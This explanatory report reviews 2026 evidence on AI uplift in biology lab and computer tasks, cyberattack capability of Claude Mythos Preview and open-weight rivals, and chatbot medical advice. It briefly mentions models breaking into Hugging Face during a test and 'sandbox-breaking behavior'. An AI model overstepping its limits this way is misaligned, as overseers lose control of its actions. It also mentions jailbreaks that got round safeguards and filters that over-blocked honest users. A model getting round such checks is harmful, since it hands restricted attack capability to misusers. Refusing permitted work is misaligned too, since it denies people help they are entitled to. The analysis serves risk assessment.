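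Because each task had few successes, Hong and colleagues also combined all five in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a registered one, but it makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models look unlikely.

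A modest gain per task can compound over a project. If three independent tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become about 2.9 times as likely. The true figure would probably be lower because the same people tend to succeed at several tasks. The direct measurement, with four successes against five, is too imprecise to show whether gains compound this way.

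The researchers also split the four later tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even when they didn't finish.

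Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, AI users' belief that the models had helped them declined, while the internet group increasingly believed that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

Participants in the trial didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or connect the tasks into one continuous piece of work, which are some of the hardest parts of a real project. Completion rates were low even though these conditions were in some ways unusually favourable. However, the trial lasted only eight weeks, and a determined person could keep trying for longer.

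### Bad plans or unskilled hands

The obvious explanation for the result was that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) tested this explanation against the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The team came from SecureBio and RAND, an American policy research organisation.

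They concentrated on the cloning task because its first step needed only a computer. Participants had to choose the right parts from a list and a suitable method for joining them before doing anything by hand. According to the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so it looked as though just 21% (12 of 56) of the people who were ready for the hands-on step could do it.

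But many of the 56 had requested several possible parts, including the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right parts with the wrong method. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked.

| Stage of the cloning task | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | |
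| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right parts | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

The other 31 people would have failed that attempt even if an expert had done the manual work for them, so their failures are not evidence about their manual skill. Dividing by 56 counts 27 of them as hands-on failures. Of the 29 people who had a real chance, 12 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the original figure.

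Multiplying the success rates along the chain described earlier gives an overall rate of 60/77 × 29/60 × 12/29, or about 16%. About 52% of the people who requested materials failed to use a workable plan, and about 59% of those who used one failed at the bench. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore a barrier, but bad planning was nearly as large a barrier, and a better model could improve planning.

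Rodriguez and colleagues are right to say only that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as 41%", because the 29 people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The rate for all 60 would be 20% if none of the other 31 could have done the hands-on work even with a good plan, and 41% if they were just as capable as the 29. The sample is also small, so even for people like the 29, a rough 95% interval runs from 26% to 59%.

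Using each person's last attempt can also misclassify failures. Someone might have started with the right plan, failed because of clumsy technique, wrongly blamed the plan and switched to a worse one. The reanalysis would count this as a planning failure. The 41% covers only people with AI, so it doesn't measure uplift, which would require the same count for the internet group.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice and gave poor answers to badly written questions. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. This improvement supports their prediction that a new trial could find more uplift, but rerunning questions on a newer model doesn't show what a beginner would do with the answers.

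If a newer model gave all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them succeeded, roughly 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, would finish instead of 12. That is about 1.75 times the internet group's rate, compared with 0.85 times in the trial. This is an optimistic estimate of the effect of better planning alone. To raise the rate further, AI would also have to get more people started or help them with the bench work.

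### Beginners working on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners using AI and the internet with beginners using the internet alone, on biology tasks that need only a computer. Scale AI, a company that supplies and evaluates AI training data, and SecureBio led the collaboration. The study found a much larger effect than Active Site did.

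The study had two groups. The first was 10 people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, who answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The second group was 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, usually for a single coding task.

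The tasks came from eight benchmarks. Six used written or multiple-choice questions on subjects including virology, human pathogens and molecular biology. The other two involved coding and longer problems. People had from 1.5 to 13 hours, depending on the benchmark.

AI raised overall accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a large effect. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of correct answers per wrong answer rather than accuracy itself.

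Beginners with AI did better than beginners without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. On virology troubleshooting, beginners scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. On human pathogens, beginners scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it, while experts scored 31.0%. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The fourth was molecular biology, where they scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%.

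The experts in this comparison worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had up to 90 minutes on the same kinds of test. The result shows that beginners with AI and plenty of time can match the answers experts give quickly without it, but not that they have become experts.

The models often did better alone than when beginners used them. On molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as beginners using AI. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, models alone scored 60.5%, against 42.2% for beginners using AI. Some beginners probably asked poor questions or overruled correct answers. Most tried to check what the models told them, which can make an answer worse if the person lacks the relevant knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that deferring more to the models was associated with better results.

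But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, beginners with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. So even people without expertise can sometimes improve on what a model does alone. Participants remained overconfident even with AI. When they said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without AI.

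The study's design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten people answered most of the questions, so their individual habits could have affected the results. The researchers also alternated the conditions instead of assigning them at random. Some participants had worked on testing AI models, which probably made them better than ordinary beginners at getting useful answers. A few also found some of the test questions online.

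The models' safeguards did little to stop participants who used AI. In their written comments, 89.6% of them gave no sign of trouble getting past safeguards, though they may not have mentioned every refusal.

### Why the two studies differ

Participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all from the first half of 2025, so better models can't explain most of the gap.

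The kind of task explains part of the difference. A test question states the problem clearly, and someone who copies a correct answer from the model gets full marks. In the laboratory, participants had to work out what to ask, recognise bad advice and then do the work. A task also needed several things to go right in a row, so one piece of bad advice could make it fail.

How much AI helped probably depended on how well the person could describe the problem to the model, as well as on whether the task was physical. Choosing the parts for the cloning task required only a computer, yet more than two-fifths of the people who requested materials got it wrong.

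The internet group's performance also limits how large the uplift can be. In cell culture, 55.3% succeeded without AI, so even a perfect assistant could have multiplied the success rate by only 1.8. The limit was nearly twentyfold on virology questions, where 5.1% of answers were right without AI.

The one benchmark on which AI gave no advantage was a long virology problem. People scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they gave every participant the main scientific paper on the subject. AI seemed to add little when people already had the right source. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this test, so the result is only suggestive.

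Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the laboratory trial's imprecision, since its main result does not rule out a ratio of 2.6. But even the upper end of its combined estimate, 2.62 per task, is below the roughly 3.4-fold gain in accuracy on the computer tasks. Mid-2025 models therefore probably affected practical laboratory success less than they affected written answers.

### The debate over tacit knowledge

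All of this reflects a disagreement about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, describe three kinds. Somatic knowledge is physical, such as muscle memory. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. Communal knowledge exists in the coordinated work of a team.

Jia and other scientists at SecureBio argue that people worried about biological weapons put too much trust in hands-on laboratory skill as a barrier. Basic techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, and many procedures tolerate mistakes. Learning to judge unfamiliar failures takes years, but they think some dangerous outcomes don't require that ability. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so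 laboratory skill can't be very rare.

The Active Site trial gives them some support. The researchers expected cell culture to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves. The reanalysis of the cloning task also found that people who had a workable plan succeeded more often than the original count suggested.

But a person learning in secret would lack the teachers that most people with biology degrees had. Even in a well-equipped laboratory with unlimited retries, only about 6% of participants completed the three core tasks. Of the 29 people with a workable plan for cloning, 17 still failed. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach some skills better than text, which fits both groups' preference for YouTube.

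The evidence best supports the view that the need for physical skill slows beginners down but isn't a dependable long-term defence, because many of them can learn the basics in weeks. Choosing a sound plan and working out why something failed may be harder to learn alone, and models are improving at both. In OpenAI's June comparison of Rosalind and GPT-5.5, for example, the largest gain was in laboratory troubleshooting.

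A trial could test this more directly by adding a third group that receives a correct plan from a human expert and no AI. If its members still mostly failed, hands-on skill would be the main barrier. If they did much better than people with only the internet, planning would be the main barrier, and researchers could see how much of that benefit a current model provides.

Such trials are slow and take a lot of organising. Active Site's trial took eight weeks and required a fully equipped laboratory and 153 participants paid by the hour. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, all three developers had released newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running a randomised trial every six months if possible, and says the main shortage is of skilled staff, not money. It also calls for pilot studies of people who already have expertise,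 the kind who can get access to Rosalind.

Benchmarks cost much less than trials, but they become less informative over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks are no longer informative, although some difficult ones still separate stronger models from weaker ones. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a newer benchmark of 100 tasks on interpreting raw results from routine experiments. These tasks are closer to what a struggling beginner needs, but no beginners take part in the benchmark.

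Even a large uplift in a trial wouldn't translate directly into an equal increase in risk, because an outbreak caused by people would require more than success in the laboratory. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the chance of such an outbreak.

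## Claude Mythos Preview and the step from coding to cyberattack

Most of a cyberattack happens on computers, so it has no close equivalent to the manual work that stopped many of Active Site's beginners. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers didn't intend, such as reading another person's files. An exploit is code or data that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. To break in through a flaw, an attacker also needs a working exploit. A defender who finds the flaw first can go straight to writing the patch.

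On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer it to the public. Unlike GPT-Rosalind, this was a general-purpose model. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. The model's *System Card* (2026) states that Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this restriction. Anthropic withheld the model because of what it saw in testing.

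### What the model could do

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. These discoveries are good evidence of skill because the model can't have memorised flaws that nobody knew about.

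Retries are also cheap in this field. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If a single run has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a particular flaw, a thousand independent runs have about an 86% chance of finding it at least once.

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write code that exploits it. To test this skill, Anthropic gave its models flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser, and asked for working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. The system card describes a test of 250 attempts, which would put Mythos Preview's success rate at about 72%.

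This was easier than attacking a real browser, because Anthropic had removed the barrier that normally contains damage from a malicious web page, along with other defences. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, so the number of usable flaws was much smaller than the 181 exploits might suggest. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models.

Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This suggests a large uplift for non-specialists. But they worked at an AI company, and Carlini and colleagues describe no comparison group, so the anecdote doesn't measure that uplift.

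### General skill or direct training

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy (the ability to work for long periods without guidance). This is plausible, since a model that understands a program well enough to repair it also understands a good deal about how the program can fail.

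Soon after the announcement, a researcher with no inside information suggested a different cause, which was that Anthropic had probably trained the model directly on security tasks through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Security suits it because a computer can check whether an attempt worked, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Anthropic could also have turned the security exercises it used for safety testing into training material. The model's gains were largest in security, substantial in coding and smaller in most other areas, which looks like the result of targeted training.

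The uneven gains are weak evidence, though, because success at a long task can jump when each step becomes more reliable. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps that must all work. At 60% reliability per step, the exploit succeeds 0.6% of the time, and at 97% it succeeds 74% of the time. The jump in the Firefox test was about that large, and it could happen whether the added reliability came from general coding practice or from security exercises. Anthropic's index of general ability also rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the trend, so the improvement wasn't confined to security.

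Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so its statement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But a large collection of coding tasks could include finding bugs, or even security puzzles, without anyone intending to produce a skilled attacker, and the word "explicitly" doesn't rule that out. The system card describes the training only in general terms, so outsiders can't check.

A later Chinese model shows that training after the initial, most expensive stage can produce a jump of this kind. Z.ai states in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately had the model practise security tasks to get better at finding flaws.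 Yet Z.ai also calls the result "emergent" and says the skill developed faster than it expected. GLM-5.3 also improved greatly at ordinary coding, so even here it is hard to separate the effect of security practice from that of better general coding.

To separate them, a developer could train two copies of a model in the same way, but leave every security task out of one copy's training, and then test both on exploits that neither had seen. Anthropic could also let an independent auditor count the security tasks in Mythos Preview's training and compare versions of the model saved before and after those tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that an early version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in security skill, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. It would help to know what Anthropic did between the two versions.

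The answer matters for forecasting. If hacking skill follows from coding skill, every company that builds a better programming assistant will also build a model that is better at hacking, even unintentionally, and rising coding scores will give some warning. If hacking skill needs direct training, a company can choose to leave it out, but one that wants it could quickly train it into an existing model, and coding scores might show little beforehand. Planning for only one of these possibilities is unsafe, because Anthropic's account supports the first and GLM-5.3 supports the second.

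### Epoch's index of cyber capability

To measure how unusual Mythos Preview was, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected about fifteen security tests, most of which covered exploit development, and combined the scores into one number per model. A plain average wouldn't work because developers run different models on different tests, and some tests are much harder than others.

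Methods of this kind usually give each model an ability A and each test a difficulty D, and choose the values that best fit all the known scores:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

Here s is how sharply a test separates weak models from strong ones. If s is 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A model two units better should score 88%, and one four units better should score 98%. So a two-unit gain in ability adds 38 percentage points in the middle of the scale but only ten near the top.

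This helps explain a dispute from the spring, when critics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Both models scored near the top of those tests, where a large difference in ability barely changes the scores. Some testers had also used the early version of Mythos Preview. Newer and harder tests showed the gap between the two models.

Epoch then drew a straight line through the index scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of this trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, reaching in April a level expected around November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. It is therefore fairly certain that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, but not by how much, and its interval overlaps slightly with GPT-5.5's.

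The index tracks attack better than defence because only one of its tests is explicitly about defending. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four tests, one of which Anthropic created, and many of the scores come from the developers. Like the biology benchmarks, the index compares models and doesn't measure uplift.

### A clear jump in exploits, a less clear one in finding flaws

Two of the harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came from academic researchers. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work with them. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and splits exploit development into 16 abilities that a program checks. ExploitGym covers 898 repaired flaws in a wider range of software and gives a model two hours on each. An older test, CyberGym, requires a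 model only to show that a described flaw exists.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 83% | 67% |
| ExploitGym, working exploits out of 898 | 157 | 15 |
| ExploitBench, full control out of 41 | 21 | 0 |

The older model could already reproduce most flaws but could rarely exploit them. No other model gained full control with the standard ExploitBench setup. ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60–70% of its flaws can be exploited in this way. If the share is 65%, the figure Epoch uses, Mythos Preview's 157 successes on the test are about 27% of the possible cases. However, ExploitGym's standard setup switches off some security protections, while ExploitBench leaves the browser engine's main barrier in place.

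It is harder to say how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. At 21 organisations that Epoch followed, the number of serious flaws recorded exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. The rise coincided with both Mythos Preview's arrival and Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free use of the model. The number of flaws found is roughly the amount spent on searching multiplied by the number found per dollar. The May figure is 3.6 times the 2025 level, so if spending had tripled, the model would need to find only about 1.2 times as many flaws per dollar to account for the rise. Nobody has published the change in spending, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from a better model.

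Earlier models were already good at this work. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in February, more than anyone had reported in any month of 2025. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* (2026) reports that Mozilla, the browser's developer, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 over the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and its engineers' much better methods of directing the models and filtering the results.

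Mythos Preview found much less in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. It reported one real flaw of low severity and four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Experts had examined curl's code unusually thoroughly, and the project had reportedly already used several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find. This is marginal risk from the defender's side, since a strong model adds little where older tools have already searched. Most software has been examined far less than curl, so this result doesn't show what the model would find elsewhere.

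The best test would give an old and a new model the same code and budget and count the confirmed flaws. Anthropic came close when it ran its models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused 250 to 275 of the two mildest kinds of crash, and Mythos Preview caused 595, more than twice as many. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, something Opus 4.6 never did. Both models had the same number of runs, but their costs may have differed, and the test mixes finding flaws with exploiting them. Still, the results suggest that Mythos Preview improved at finding flaws, but much less than it improved at exploiting them.

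Epoch thinks much of the model's practical advantage in discovery comes from how well it sorts its findings. Security professionals who reviewed 198 of its reports for Anthropic agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. A maintainer who gets a hundred reports, most of them wrong, may stop reading them, so fewer false alarms lead to more repairs even if the number of real flaws reported stays the same.

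### Attacks from start to finish

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on isolated expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested it on a longer attack in a simulated company network, where taking control requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

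Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, finishing 30% of the time would require about 96% reliability at each one. With only ten attempts, a rough 95% interval for the success rate runs from 11% to 60%. Even so, the later steps, where AI agents had struggled in the tests that Anterola and colleagues cite, no longer reliably stop them.

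The model at first failed to complete a second simulation, of a network that controls industrial equipment. Epoch reports that the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

These networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Each attack began with the model already inside the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access, but that the tests can't show how it would do against well-defended ones. Performance was still improving when the model reached the limit on computation, so the results may understate what someone with a larger budget could achieve.

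Many real attackers were getting much less out of AI at the time. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that many of the AI-made exploits and malware researchers had seen in use were poor quality, and that attackers' skill with AI lagged behind their ambitions. By August, though, researchers had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

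### Why defenders gain, and how slow patching cancels the gain

Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, they often have access that outsiders lack, and one patch protects everyone who installs it. An attacker has to find a flaw that the defenders missed. Carlini and colleagues compare the new models to fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to see what breaks. People once feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers, but they are now a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually too, but think attackers could benefit more in the short term.

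Defence, like attack, requires a series of steps. Finding a flaw protects nobody until a maintainer confirms it and releases a patch, and users install it. Models have made finding flaws much faster, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) identifies confirming, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers for a while, because the change shows where the flaw was. Working back from a patch to an exploit used to require scarce experts. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do it for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. The ability is no longer limited to restricted models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how the group's researchers used GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

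Suppose a company installs patches 20 days after their release. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit from a patch, the company installs the patch before the exploit is ready. If a model cuts that to one day, the company is exposed for 19 days with every patch. More patches then mean more periods of exposure. A company that installs patches within a day benefits from every flaw defenders find, while a slow one may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

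The rise in recorded flaws that Epoch found can't show by itself whether attackers or defenders are gaining. Suppose the number recorded in a year doubles from 50,000 to 100,000. If attackers exploit 1% of them in both years, the number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000, even though the share stays the same. If defenders found all the extra flaws and attackers exploited none of them, the share would fall by half. Counts like these also leave out flaws that attackers use without anyone noticing, and don't measure how much damage each one did.

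The backlog of repairs looks worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and reported another 4,866 to maintainers, so about one in 23 had a recorded fix. More may have been fixed if the list is slow to include repairs. The share was below 1% in April, but Anthropic had only just begun reporting the flaws then.

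### Project Glasswing and one model in two forms

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's attempt to give defenders a head start. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model. Besides free use of the model, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare.

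On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms that differ only in their safeguards. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for everyone, and its safeguards passed requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of defenders. OpenAI's vetting of GPT-Rosalind customers works in a similar way, but Rosalind's training also gave it somewhat different skills from the public model.

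Anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards therefore has much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that both were available again by 1 July, with a new filter that stops that technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still got through and attempts were independent, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. But repeated attempts are easy to notice, and Anthropic can close an account.

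Filtering is hard here because so much security work is dual-use. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sorted requests into three groups. The first covers requests that almost never have a legitimate purpose, such as building self-spreading malware. The second, which includes writing exploits, has some legitimate uses but could do great harm. The third, which includes looking for flaws, is usually harmless. For its vetted partners, Anthropic monitored all three groups but blocked none. For public models, it planned to block the first group and most of the second.

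The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's programme for security professionals has had three levels of access since October. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If so, most of the requests it no longer blocks were harmless, and the earlier filter blocked many honest users.

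Restrictions can also hurt defenders more directly. In July two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Hugging Face couldn't use leading American models to investigate because their safeguards blocked the work, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2. ORF Middle East, a policy research organisation, points out that whoever draws up a list of a few hundred approved organisations can't know who will be attacked next. Wider vetting would help, but a victim can't wait long for approval during an attack.

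### How long a head start lasts

In August, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test the model's safety with selected security partners. It acknowledged that it would have no control over the model after release. Anthropic's restrictions can therefore lose their effect once open-weight developers release similarly capable models.

Estimates of that limit are fairly similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the best open-weight models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap was about 4 months on separate tasks and nearly 7 on long attacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar in security skill to Opus 4.6, released in February. In October Epoch put the gap at 6 to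 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

If open models reach Mythos Preview's level 6 to 7 months after its announcement on 7 April 2026, they will do so in October or early November. But Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend, and AISI warns that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump. If they stay 6 to 7 months behind the old trend, they will reach that level 13 to 14 months after the announcement, in May or June 2027. If they jump too, they could reach it much sooner; GLM-5.3's exploit score more than doubled in about two months.

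The gap also depends on the skill. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4, compared with 78.0 for Fable 5 and 76.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-weight models have caught up at reproducing known flaws but not at exploiting them, which is the skill that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate over access to Mythos moot. That seems too strong, because each new restricted model gives vetted defenders another few months with better tools than most attackers have, as long as the closed developers stay ahead. How much defenders can do in that time depends on how fast they patch. Six months is ample for a browser that updates itself, but it does very little for a hospital machine or factory controller that its owner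 updates every few years, if ever. Those systems benefit more from measures that don't depend on a patch, such as keeping them off the open internet.

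## Medical knowledge and the safety of medical advice

Few people who ask a chatbot about a headache or a feverish child mean any harm, so the main concern in medicine is harm from relying on the model rather than misusing it. Greater medical knowledge does not necessarily make a model's users safer. Language models already score well enough on medical exam questions to pass the American licensing exam, but these scores do not measure whether users make better decisions.

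### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Oxford trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill in everyday life and revised them until they agreed on the right response, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

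The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose a response and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 answers per group between August and October 2024.

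They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%.

The chatbot users chose the right response about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions, so the chatbots gave negative uplift on that measure. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users' (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that roughly 45% of the control group named one.

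British adults with a sore stomach can use a good free website, whereas the beginners struggled to answer biology questions with the internet alone. Having that website limits how much a chatbot could have helped the adults, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot users did worse.

### Where the models' knowledge was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often a model had mentioned a relevant condition.

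| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop between the first two rows comes largely from what users typed. A model working alone had the whole scenario, but in conversation it had only what the user told it. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which made narrow answers more likely.

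The second drop is larger. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but in at most half that share of final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right. Someone picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users' judgement added very little.

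The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Better conversation would help less with choosing a response, because the models were weaker at that to begin with. Participants across all four groups chose correctly 43% of the time. If they had given the models every detail and followed their advice completely, they would have chosen correctly about 56% of the time.

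Tests without human users didn't predict these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

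The trial is limited because its participants weren't ill, its scenarios covered common conditions, and all three models are now old. A newer model might ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss. It's harder to guess whether such a model would also help people choose among its suggestions.

### How often the answers are unsafe

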